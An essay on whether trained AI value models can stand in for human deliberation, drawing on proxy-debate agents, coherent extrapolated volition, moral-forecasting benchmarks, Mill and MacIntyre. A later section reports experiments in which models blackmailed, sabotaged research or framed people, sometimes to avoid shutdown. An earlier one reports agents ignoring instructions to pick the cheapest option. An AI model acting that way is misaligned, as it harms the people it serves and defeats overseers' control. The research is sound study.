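# Can learned models of human values stand in for living human deliberation?

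## What it would mean for a model to stand in for deliberation

A learned value model is any trained AI system that represents what people value. The term covers assistants trained on a written statement of principles, the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots, and the notes that a personal assistant program keeps about its user. Some researchers now propose that such systems judge, vote or deliberate on behalf of absent people, and a few have built software that does this.

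*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents, programs that can act without step-by-step instructions, debate in place of their users. Each agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a free-text memory. It then checks the open debates at intervals the user has chosen and joins those for which it rates its memory of the user as sufficient. In each debate, it posts a short opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements that agents have proposed as the group's common position, and sometimes adds its own. A voting rule then picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs. The user need not be present for the debate or even know that it exists.

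Suppose one of these debates concerns how governments should regulate the technical safety of AI. A user has told the agent about their job, their politics and a general unease about technology, but has never thought about regulation. The agent can still decide that it knows enough, and a reasoned opinion then appears under the user's name. The opinion may be sensible, but it is hard to say what would make it the user's own.

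### How values get into a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls arguably the most common approach to alignment. Human raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many of these choices, the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual fitting rule sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, and a much higher score for A makes a preference for A nearly certain. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher scores. The formula includes the raters' choices but not their reasons, so two people who prefer the same answer for opposite reasons affect the model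 in the same way.

A developer can also write the values down in a constitution, a document of principles. The model compares or rewrites its own answers in light of those principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Company staff may write the constitution, but they don't have to. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) points to "collective constitutional AI", a method for training a model on the values of a chosen population.

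Habermolt's interviews, by contrast, don't change the model. The memory is text that the agent reads before writing an opinion. The model must rely on its earlier training for anything the text leaves out.

After training, the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay fixed until the developer trains it again. The model can still receive news through a search or a user's message, but it weighs that news with dispositions that date from its training. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent with memory can keep adapting its picture of the user. In principle this keeps the picture current, but in practice somebody has to supply the corrections. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt had ever revised one. The figures don't show whether the other 83 were content with what their agents had written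 or had never looked at it. Even a user who does correct the memory changes only the opinions that the agent will write later. Those it has already posted in similar debates stand until the user finds and edits each of them.

Political debate by proxy is still a small experiment (Habermolt had 159 agents when Low and colleagues wrote), but personal agents have become a mass product. OpenAI launched agents called dots on September 29, 2026, and its announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls them "an extension of you". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), adds that a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "find ways to help before you ask", for example by watching for apartments that suit the user's budget and tastes,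 or by noticing a price cut on a television and starting a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can now sign in to websites and that a separate feature completes purchases with the user's approval. According to Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, dots are meant to compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

Most of this is errands, and the approval step keeps the user in the decision. But errands also involve values, and an agent can get them wrong. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) gave 13 agents access to personal information about users and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programs in about 325,000 trials. Eight of the underlying models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even though the requests were identical. Some agents did so even when explicitly told to find the cheapest option.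 They acted on what they inferred this sort of person would want instead of what the person had asked for.

A model that can run errands for a user needs little further engineering to act for them in collective decisions, since both tasks require a memory of the user and permission to act on it. Anthis and colleagues list several such schemes that researchers have proposed or tried, including proxies for shareholder votes, agents that attend meetings for absent coworkers, and delegates that negotiate.

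### Advising, mediating and replacing

Deliberation here means people exchanging reasons about what to do or value, in a way that can change their minds. That possibility distinguishes it from a poll or vote, which combines the preferences people already have. Political theorists have defended deliberation largely because it changes those preferences. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual hope that people who encounter balanced information and opposing arguments will reach more considered judgments.

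Deliberation happens inside wider practices. A practice is a shared human activity, such as raising children, judging disputes or arguing politics, in which people teach, apply and correct values. Much of a practice involves no argument. Children learn what is fair by dividing things with their siblings and hearing the complaints. Courts refine their idea of reasonable care as they decide accident cases, and higher courts sometimes correct them.

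AI can enter these activities in several roles, which much of the enthusiasm and alarm about "AI in democracy" conflates. One role is advising. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents a prototype in which an AI agent asks a person what they believe about a contested topic, why, and how strongly. The agent asks about anything vague, then writes a summary for the person to confirm or amend. The person still does the valuing, and the software helps them articulate it.

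A model can mediate between people. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine of Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), which uses participants' written opinions and their criticisms of earlier drafts to produce a statement that the group might accept. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and *Agora* (2026) lists the reasons as clarity, informativeness and perceived impartiality. Machine mediation can handle more opinions than any human chairperson could, but a person still has to write each opinion.

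A model stands in for a person only when it supplies the opinion that person would otherwise give. An AI representative, meaning an agent that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of an absent person, does this. Research on such agents is fairly new. According to *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), studies of AI in group decisions have often treated the software as an assistant.

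The boundaries blur in practice. Someone who approves an agent's draft without reading it has handed over the decision, and someone who always takes an adviser's advice has done much the same. A workable test is whether the person's own reasoning had a real chance to change the result. By that test, Habermolt's agents replace people rather than advise them, because an opinion counts as soon as the agent posts it, though people can reverse this on the editing page.

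Many people seem to care about this difference. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, and some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". That objection applies to AI that pushes advice on people as well as AI that represents them. When Anthis and colleagues had 746 participants try both joining a discussion and sending an agent, most preferred to take part themselves, though they liked the agent better than giving their input to a single AI system. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recommend using such agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

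### Three standards of fidelity

A model that represents someone's values faithfully could be matching any of at least three things. These are easy to confuse because two of them coincide at the moment of training.

Suppose a model is trained on what Americans wrote and told pollsters about divorce in the 1950s, when most states required a spouse to prove fault, such as adultery or cruelty, to end a marriage. When asked whether couples should be free to divorce just because they have grown unhappy, the model answers much as the majority of that decade would have. It then has fidelity to the record, meaning that it matches the values people held when the data were collected. Developers routinely check this by keeping some survey answers out of the training data and measuring how well the model predicts them.

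The same answer fails if the standard is fidelity to present values, meaning the values people hold now. Every American state today allows divorce without proof of fault, and a model that still argued for requiring it would misrepresent most of the people it acted for. Tomašev and colleagues represent the values a user currently holds as a list of numbers V and the assistant's model of those values as another list M. They define the alignment error as the distance between the two, ‖V − M‖. If the model never updates, the error grows as V moves away from M. Retraining on fresh data reduces the error, at least until the user's values change again.

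Fidelity to future deliberation is a stricter demand. The model must match the values people would reach by deliberating themselves. The 1950s model fails here too if Americans of that decade, given time and a serious exchange of arguments, would have rejected the majority view. Very likely many of them would have, because some of the later arguments against the fault rule were already available, including that couples staged adultery to satisfy the courts. But attitudes to divorce also shifted for reasons that had little to do with argument, such as women's rising earnings, so today's opinion is an imperfect guide to what a well-informed discussion in 1955 would have concluded. It is also an imperfect guide to what a discussion today would conclude. A model retrained on this year's surveys would reproduce whatever views the public has not yet thought through, for instance on what divorced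 people owe their former stepchildren.

The standards can conflict. The 1950s record includes dissenters, and a capable model might reason from their arguments to a conclusion that most people rejected at the time. This is extrapolation, which means inferring what people would value with more knowledge, time or reflection. The model's answer might meet the third standard but fail the first, because a rater in 1955 would have marked it wrong.

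Alignment researchers have long used the term "informed preferences" for something close to this third target. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, describes several goals that researchers give to AI systems. These include following a person's revealed preferences, which show in behaviour, and following their informed preferences, which are what they would want if rational and informed. Shen, Knearem and colleagues object that finding informed preferences requires researchers to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. The same objection applies to extrapolation, which is also harder because an informed preference belongs to one idealised individual, while the result of a deliberation also depends on who else is in the room and what they say.

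This makes the third standard awkward to test. Checking it directly means holding the deliberation and comparing the results, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Researchers can do this for a sample of questions and hope that success carries over to the rest. Low and colleagues cite a formal target similar to this standard, from Daniel Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which a representative is faithful if it leads the group to the outcome that the absent person would have brought about by taking part.

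The Habermolt user with no view on AI regulation is a hard case for this reason. The user has no past or present opinion on the question for the agent to reproduce. The memory may record broader commitments that bear on it, but the user would have had to deliberate to get from those to a verdict. The agent's opinion could count as the user's only by the third standard.

Which standard matters most depends on the use. A historian might need only the record. An agent that books flights needs its user's present preferences, including any just stated. A model that will decide public questions for years must meet the third standard. One that met only the first could do lasting harm if people came to rely on it. The risk is value lock-in, in which current values become so entrenched that later correction is unlikely. Tomašev and colleagues associate this risk with alignment that does not adapt,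 because a trusted assistant may draw its users back towards the values it learned from them earlier.

### Kept copies and living populations

Conservation biologists have faced a similar choice for decades. Ex situ conservation keeps a species outside its natural habitat, as seeds in a freezer or animals in a zoo. In situ conservation protects it where it lives and continues to adapt. By analogy, a trained model is an ex situ copy of human values, and the values themselves remain in situ as long as people keep using them with one another.

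Conservation allows a comparison that is not yet possible with AI. Biologists can take seeds out of storage, grow them beside the descendants of plants that stayed in the field, and measure how far the two have diverged. Nobody has kept a value model for forty years while the people it was trained on went on arguing. Seeds differ from opinions, so a loss in one does not prove a loss in the other. But the biological cases show what can happen to a faithful copy while the original keeps changing, and which remedies have helped.

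One view is that a good enough model can extend people's values by working out what they would conclude on reflection, so that they need not do all of that work themselves. Another is that values depend on the living practices in which people teach and correct them, so a model cut off from those practices will go wrong, however accurate its record of people's values.

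## The case for letting a model carry values forward

The case starts from how badly people often deliberate. A moral argument can take generations to end a common practice, and many of those who benefit from the practice never hear the argument. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) notes that people who are not very old can remember segregated buses, and he wonders whether "we too look like barbarians" to people in the near future. He lists current practices that later generations may call crimes, including keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Some of these suggestions sound far-fetched, but slavery also seemed normal to many of the people who lived with it.

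Deliberation also tends to include only the people who turn up, and it is easy to manipulate. A public frightened by a war or misled by propaganda may give up protections it would want back ten years later. A model trained beforehand would still represent the older values, along with many of the reasons people gave for them. It could also compare more arguments in a day than most citizens have time for in a lifetime.

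Keeping AI out of moral questions may no longer be possible. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *ProgressGym* (2024) that language models already influence what their users believe, and that models trained on today's preferences can entrench today's moral blind spots. If so, a model that looks beyond current opinion might do less harm than the ones people already use. Yudkowsky hoped that such a system would "give humanity a breathing space to grow up".

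### Working out what people would want

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a distinction between what people decide and what he calls their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. His volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and still gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

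Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to everyone alive. A superintelligent AI would model each person's mind, work out how their wishes would change under much better conditions for thinking, and act on the resulting wishes that people share. Ideally, it would find the opinions a person would hold after learning more, thinking for a year and growing up for another fifty years.

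Yudkowsky's first condition is that the imagined people "knew more", as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. The second is that they "thought faster", by which he also means better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. The third is that they "were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve, supposedly to protect others but in fact out of hatred, which Fred believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition. The last condition is that they "had grown up farther together". The AI must model how they would affect one another, because someone who reached all their conclusions "alone in a padded cell" would miss the social influences that make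 people kinder. CEV is therefore meant to achieve fidelity to future deliberation by simulating it.

The AI then has to combine billions of extrapolated wishes, some of them unreliable. Yudkowsky would give a wish less weight if it is hard to predict (spread), contradicts itself (muddle), or would be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). Under these rules, a strong and settled wish among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

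Yudkowsky revised part of this within two days of writing it. He came to see CEV mainly as a first step, in which the AI works out what process humanity would want to replace CEV, and he no longer wanted the discounting rules to constrain that step. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says the AI should act only to the extent that most extrapolated people would want the same things. It also reserves CEV for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets, and no developer is in that position today.

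Extrapolation might also reveal that most people are selfish. Yudkowsky accepts that if only a fifth of humanity cared about fairness, the rest might choose rules that let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the system to prevent this, because the programmers would then be ruling everyone else. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve it or switch the system off.

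The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) raises a deeper problem in *On the limits of idealized values*: idealising a person may have no single result. If programmers write the goal of maximising paperclips into a robot's code, they can make the robot more intelligent and check that the goal is still there. Humans have no such line of code. Their desires, principles and habits conflict, and idealising someone is meant to turn these into a consistent set of values. Nobody can test the procedure by asking whether it preserved the person's values, because on this theory those values are whatever the procedure produces.

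Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and asks whether the idealised self of an altruist who knows it would do the same to them would read it. Afterwards the altruist would call the change an insight, though beforehand they might well call it brainwashing. The order in which someone reads, travels and meets people may also matter, so that two equally well-informed versions of one person end up with different values. In a more extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith cannot understand, and thinks that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that any fact determines whether this version of him has become wise or merely alien.

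More information would not settle which procedure to use, since a person who knows everything still has to decide how to weigh one value against another. People could pick the procedure they now favour, but they may be torn about that as well, or mistaken. Leaving the choice to their idealised selves is circular, because the procedure determines who those selves are. Their approval would also be weak evidence for the procedure, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith grants that many idealised versions of a person might agree on a good deal and could be useful advisers. But he thinks people must choose how far to listen to them, and that this means actively creating themselves, often in the present.

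Yudkowsky's partial answer is that CEV should leave options open where extrapolations diverge and wait for people to decide. But the AI would measure that divergence with a procedure someone had already chosen, and Carlsmith's objection applies to that choice. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different, equally stable endpoints, and says he could accept any that gave people a good world. A more cautious defender might propose extrapolating in small steps, with each slightly better-informed version of a person approving the next. Each step would be open to inspection, although the order of the steps could still affect the result.

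Extrapolation therefore seems strongest where people agree on the aim but are wrong about a fact, as Fred is about the boxes. Knowing more would also help people decide what divorced people owe their former stepchildren, but the answer could still depend on how the AI weighed loyalty against freedom.

Yudkowsky himself thinks that an ordinary person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". An AI representative in a public debate looks much more like this ordinary helper than like a superintelligence, so by this rule it should stay close to what its user would recognise. Yudkowsky also worries about people consulting coherent extrapolated volition itself for moral answers. "We should invent our own philosophies," he writes, or one day people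 will ask their extrapolated volition a question and learn that asking it is the only method they have left.

### Forecasting moral change

Nobody has records of idealised people, but historical texts record how real people's values changed. ProgressGym is a software framework for testing whether AI can learn from that record. Qiu and colleagues gathered 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches. For each of nine centuries, they trained two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, on the writing of the time. These 18 models serve as stand-ins for the people of each century. They measured a model's values with 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and summarised the answers as a list of 19 numbers. They compared an AI with a century by calculating how closely their lists point in the same direction.

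The framework sets three tasks. In PG-Follow, an AI receives preferences from one century after another and has to keep up with them. In PG-Predict, it has to get close to the values of centuries it has not yet seen. For each century, the score adds the AI's best match with that century or any later one, so a close match with the last century counts nine times. In PG-Coevolve, the AI's answers also retrain the stand-ins for the next century, so the AI can speed up or slow down the change it is learning from.

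Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. One retrains the AI on the latest century's preferences, and the other extends the trend and trains on the forecast. Suppose +1 means that people preferred answer A and −1 that they preferred answer B. A straight-line forecast is twice the latest value minus the one before. If one century preferred B and the next preferred A, the forecast is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, a stronger push towards A than the latest value of 1. A second-order forecast also allows for change that is speeding up or slowing down.

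Forecasting had no consistent advantage over simple retraining, and straight-line forecasts never scored highest. The researchers tried both approaches with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. On PG-Predict, the task designed for forecasting, simple retraining with DPO scored 31.7 and the best forecaster 31.3. With reinforcement learning, second-order forecasting scored 29.5 and simple retraining 23.3. Second-order forecasting also scored higher on PG-Coevolve with DPO, by 39.0 to 36.7, but forecasting with reinforcement learning damaged the models so badly on that task that they could no longer follow instructions.

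Qiu and colleagues call these results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". Nearly all the texts are in English, and the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. One reason may be that every model, including the "13th-century" one, began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern writing before it was trained on texts from the period.

Even a perfect forecast of how values will change would not settle whether the change is an improvement. In the ProgressGym texts, religious content peaks in the 16th century and drops sharply after the 17th, which some readers will count as progress and others as a loss. Qiu and colleagues say they assume no direction of moral progress, but the prediction score gives later centuries more weight, which in effect treats later values as better. Over shorter periods, that assumption can be badly wrong. In 1900, someone extending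 the previous 25 years' trend in the American South would have predicted even fewer rights for Black citizens.

A defender can reply that such reversals average out over nine centuries, and that nobody has to obey a forecast. People could treat it as a hypothesis about what they may come to regret, then examine the arguments themselves. This is a sensible use of the method, but people would still do the deliberating, with the forecast as advice.

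### Updating without end

A model that keeps learning from people might not need to forecast anything. A developer could retrain it every month, or let a personal agent revise its picture of the user after each conversation. Such a model would have dropped the fault requirement for divorce when the public did. In ProgressGym, simple retraining with DPO did better than every forecaster at both following and predicting values. It made little difference whether the researchers built each century's model on the previous one or started afresh.

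A model that is regularly updated to follow people's values would represent their present values well. Qiu and colleagues object that a model which only follows people will tend to reinforce the status quo, including its blind spots. Such a model also can't preserve values through a bad period, because updating it during a public panic makes it reflect the panic. To prevent that, the developer must reject some updates, and somebody has to decide which changes of mind are mistakes. Yudkowsky's test would be whether people would endorse the change if they knew more, but applying that test still requires extrapolating from their present values.

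Fresh data may also be hard to get. Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents, and people who leave their moral reasoning to a model will form fewer new judgments for it to learn from. The judgments they do express may repeat what the model told them, a feedback loop that researchers have begun to study mathematically. One remedy would be to learn only from groups who still deliberate without the model, but useful updates would then depend on those groups continuing to do so.

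### Raising agents in many societies

The attunement proposal of 2026 would use no stored human judgments. It treats moral intuitions as rough early knowledge of what allows societies to last and flourish, much like a child's sense of how objects fall is to physics. For example, hospitality norms are strongest where travel is deadly. Codes of honour arise where no outside authority enforces agreements, and they soften once courts appear.

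Physicists discovered relativity by studying the world, and what they found contradicted their intuitions about space and time. If moral intuitions can be wrong in the same way, CEV extrapolates from the wrong thing. Attunement would instead have AI agents learn by studying societies. Its precedent is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Developers would train agents inside many simulated societies to help each one flourish, varying the members and customs. An agent trained for just one society would defend its existing arrangements, but one trained in hundreds might learn what helps in all of them.

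Flourishing is harder to score than chess, though. A society can take generations to decline. What counts as flourishing also depends partly on the values of the society's members, so the target changes as the agents learn. Scoring agents on a fixed measure, such as income or reported satisfaction, would also encourage them to raise the number without helping anyone. Because of these difficulties, the proposal is never to score flourishing. Designers would instead arrange the simulated worlds so that agents do well when they help their society.

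That leaves the designers to decide which worlds to build and what conduct those worlds reward. The proposal tentatively equates flourishing with the amount of real diversity a society can support, a standard that many religious communities would reject. So far it has no worked-out training environment and no results. Even if the proposal succeeded, it is unclear whom the agent would represent, since an agent could be right about what makes societies last without matching the values of any actual people. Lessons from artificial societies also may not apply to human ones.

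Attunement also accepts much of the view that values depend on practice. It assumes moral knowledge comes from living with others and facing the consequences, and tries to reproduce that experience in software.

### Values that evolution supplies

If human values have a source in biology, they may survive even when a practice lapses. Natural selection gave people some shared dispositions, including an aversion to incest and a sense of fairness that researchers have also found in other social primates. If a community handed every dispute about fairness to machines for a century, its children would presumably still protest when a sibling got a bigger share. An AI could study such dispositions scientifically and use them to check an old value model or to rebuild what people had forgotten. Evolution also helps explain some human errors. For example, people developed a taste for sugar and fat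 when overeating was rarely a danger, and many now eat too much of both.

However, inherited dispositions leave most moral questions open. They make it clear that human extinction would be terrible, but they do not fix the balance between individual freedom and group cohesion, which varies across societies. No gene determines whether a spouse should have to prove adultery to get a divorce. Humans also inherit a taste for dominance and a preference for their own group, while concern for all of humanity seems to be a late cultural development. And evolutionary explanations for values are much easier to propose than to test.

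Defenders can accept most of this criticism and still argue that even an incomplete ranking of outcomes would rule out the worst ones, which may be what matters most with powerful AI. They add that humans also evolved the ability to reflect on their instincts and override them. But where instincts no longer suit modern conditions, they propose asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which brings back the problems of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Human biology may well outlast any practice, but it preserves something closer to the raw material of values than to the values themselves.

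### Whether trained values carry over

Values that a model learns in one set of circumstances are of little use to later generations unless they also hold in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, in some cases to prevent its own shutdown.

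Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about the ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it reached about 1%. The most efficient training data instead showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This data worked as well as the largest set of examples closely resembling the test dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

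The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misconduct in one separate audit of its behaviour. Training on near copies of the test improved test scores but not results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained on near copies, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Anthropic changed its methods.

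In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. When the researchers trained a smaller model on similar documents, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results matter for how developers collect values. The usual reward model leaves out raters' reasons, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned far more from examples with good reasoning than from examples of good conduct alone. The cause of this difference is less certain. In the advice data, the crucial step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, which may have improved more than the reasoning. Without that step, the harmful rate was 19%, barely lower than before training. The researchers say they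 do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

Some of what the models learned may also belong to the Claude character more than to the model as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed.

The dilemmas were fairly easy moral questions, since almost everyone already condemns blackmail and framing the innocent. The hard part was acting on a settled value in an unfamiliar setting. CEV and ProgressGym involve the harder task of reaching moral conclusions that most people have not reached yet. A model could pass all of Anthropic's tests and still be no better than its users at judging whether to keep chimpanzees in cages.

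## The case that values depend on living practice

Someone can accept that people often deliberate badly and still doubt that a model should do it for them. On this view, people get their values from activities they share, such as bringing up children or settling disputes, and the same activities show them when a value has gone wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. Practices produce people's values and correct them.
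2. Reliance on models weakens those practices.
3. A model cannot do the correcting in their place.

If all three are true, a society that lets models stand in for its members will end up with a good record of its values but no working way to revise them.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. The first would fail if most of what people value came from biology, or if practices mainly passed on errors, as slave-owning households did when they taught their children that some people were property. Losing a practice would then do little harm. The second is a prediction about behaviour, and the example of chess suggests it shouldn't be taken for granted. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still play, study and argue about the game, often with a computer's help. If moral argument goes the same way, models could be as limited as critics fear without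 doing much harm, because people would still catch their mistakes. The third would fail if a model could detect and correct values that had gone wrong. People might regret the decay of their practices for other reasons, but the model would still be correcting their values.

Researchers have only begun to collect evidence from actual users about whether models weaken practices. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to shift people's ratings of immoral acts in conversations of about five minutes, and reports that the changes lasted. But friends also change each other's minds, so influence alone doesn't show that a practice is in decline.

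### Beliefs that nobody disputes

John Stuart Mill (1859) argues in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, that when people stop discussing a true opinion, they will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it and often its meaning too, until they have "only a few phrases retained by rote".

Mill's main example is the Christianity of his own day. Believers sincerely agreed that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbours as themselves, but they decided how to act by looking at what the people around them did. Mill thought the early Christians had understood the same sentences far better because they had to defend them against enemies. Once a creed has won or stopped growing, most of its members inherit it instead of adopting it, and the arguing dies down.

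A survey of Mill's contemporaries would have found wide agreement that people should give to the poor, and a model trained on the answers would have predicted the next respondent's answer very well. Its accuracy would not have shown whether it had learned a value people held or only a statement they agreed with. Data on what people did with their money would have shown that their conduct differed from their answers, but someone would still have had to judge which of the two the model should learn.

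Mill also thinks it is not enough to hear opposing arguments from one's own teachers. People must hear them from "persons who actually believe them", which seems to count against software that can argue any side on request. However, he adds that where no opponents exist, people should imagine them and supply the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. He wanted teachers to find "some contrivance" to replace lost controversy, and named Socrates's questioning and the disputations of medieval schools as earlier examples. A language model that attacks a student's opinions seems close to what he wanted. An AI representative that argues while its user is asleep does the opposite, since the user never has to defend anything.

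Mill may exaggerate the danger that undisputed beliefs become empty phrases. Most people today have never met a defender of slavery, but their opposition to it still seems meaningful. Mill himself accepts that more truths will pass beyond dispute as humanity improves, and that this gain outweighs what people lose in understanding. His argument supports the claim that discussion keeps values meaningful, but not the claim that every question must stay open for ever.

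### Moral words without the practice

Mill thought an observer could spot a dead belief by comparing it with conduct. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a loss that is much harder to see. After environmental disasters, mobs burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Later, people try to revive science from remnants such as half-chapters of books, instruments nobody knows how to use, and accounts of experiments without the theories that explained them. Children memorise parts of the periodic table. Adults debate relativity and phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They use words like "neutrino" and "mass" in fairly consistent ways, and almost none of them realises that they aren't doing science.

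A philosopher in that world who analysed how people used scientific words would find nothing wrong, because the method only describes the language as it is now. The philosopher would have to know the history to see the problem. The usual check on a value model has the same weakness. Developers could train a model on most of what these people wrote, test it on the rest, and get excellent scores without discovering the problem.

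The example also gives some hope for AI, because the revivalists worked from charred pages, whereas a large language model learns from much of what a civilisation has written, including its theories and the reasons for them. With such a model, the revivalists might have restored working physics within a few years. The model might still not have supplied what physicists never wrote down, such as how to tell a faulty instrument from a surprising result. It is hard to say how much of morality also depends on unwritten knowledge.

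MacIntyre believes that this catastrophe has already happened to morality. He cites the endless arguments over war, abortion and private schooling, in which each side reasons validly from premises the others don't share, and there is no agreed way to weigh, for instance, liberty against equality. His view is awkward for anyone who wants to protect living practice from AI, because if he is right, practices failed long before computers existed, and the people whose deliberation a model would replace are themselves reciting fragments. His hypothesis is also hard to test, since he writes that if it seemed plausible at first, it would certainly be false. Endless disagreement has simpler explanations, such as the difficulty of the questions. But the thought experiment doesn't depend on his history. A community could keep its moral vocabulary and lose the understanding behind it, and a model's accuracy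 would not reveal the loss.

MacIntyre explains what that understanding involves in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from a later chapter. He imagines bribing a child with candy to play chess. As long as the child wants only candy, the child has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to care about what only chess and games like it can offer, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination. MacIntyre calls these internal goods, and the child can't get them by cheating. He holds that people can recognise them only by taking part, and that anyone without the experience is "incompetent thereby" to judge them.

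The goals of a practice also change as people pursue them. In medieval paintings of saints, nobody asked whether the face was a good likeness. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century made likeness central, and Rembrandt then turned the realistic portrait into a kind of icon that MacIntyre calls "hitherto inconceivable". An AI that extrapolated the wishes of a painter in 1300 would have to arrive at Rembrandt's kind of portrait without anyone doing the painting in between. A sufficiently intelligent AI might manage this, but it would have to simulate the practice as well as the painter. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this when he required that the imagined people "had grown up farther together".

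None of this clearly disqualifies models as judges. MacIntyre allows that someone who never paints can become a competent judge of painting by learning systematically what painters have to teach, and a model trained on centuries of criticism has arguably done that. AlphaZero went further and learned chess by playing it. But the rules of chess fixed what counted as winning, while people who raise children or run courts have to keep revising what counts as doing those things well.

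Records of a practice can also mislead. *Culture in the Code* (2026) adopts the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's point that an act's significance depends on the relationships around it, so nobody can tell it from the act alone. The court file of a 1950s divorce might describe adultery in a hotel. A reader who knows that the law required proof of fault will suspect that the couple staged it. A model can learn this too if enough people wrote about it, but from the files alone it would overestimate how often unhappy spouses committed adultery.

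MacIntyre's account also suggests how a practice might weaken. He distinguishes practices, such as medicine, from the institutions that house them, such as hospitals. Practices need institutions to survive, but institutions deal in money, power and status, which can corrupt the practices. A company that sells AI representatives would be such an institution, and it would have commercial reasons to spare its customers the effort of arguing. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) applies MacIntyre's idea to systems that filter online content. If these systems hide other conceptions of a good life from their users, they could affect many practices at once.

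### How dependence on people limited the damage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest why culture has not gone wrong more often. They draw on the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas, customs and values as variants that people copy and change, with some becoming more common than others. Every variant has depended on people to remember it and pass it on. A recipe, a currency or a way of settling conflicts that helped a community often spread because the community did well. Harmful variants spread too, sometimes by exploiting people's weaknesses, but a custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others.

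This protected people only from the worst. An ideology in which one group must kill another can persist, since its followers do not suffer most of the harm. Kulveit and colleagues call the protection imperfect and add that people can also reflect on their culture and steer it through education, criticism and argument.

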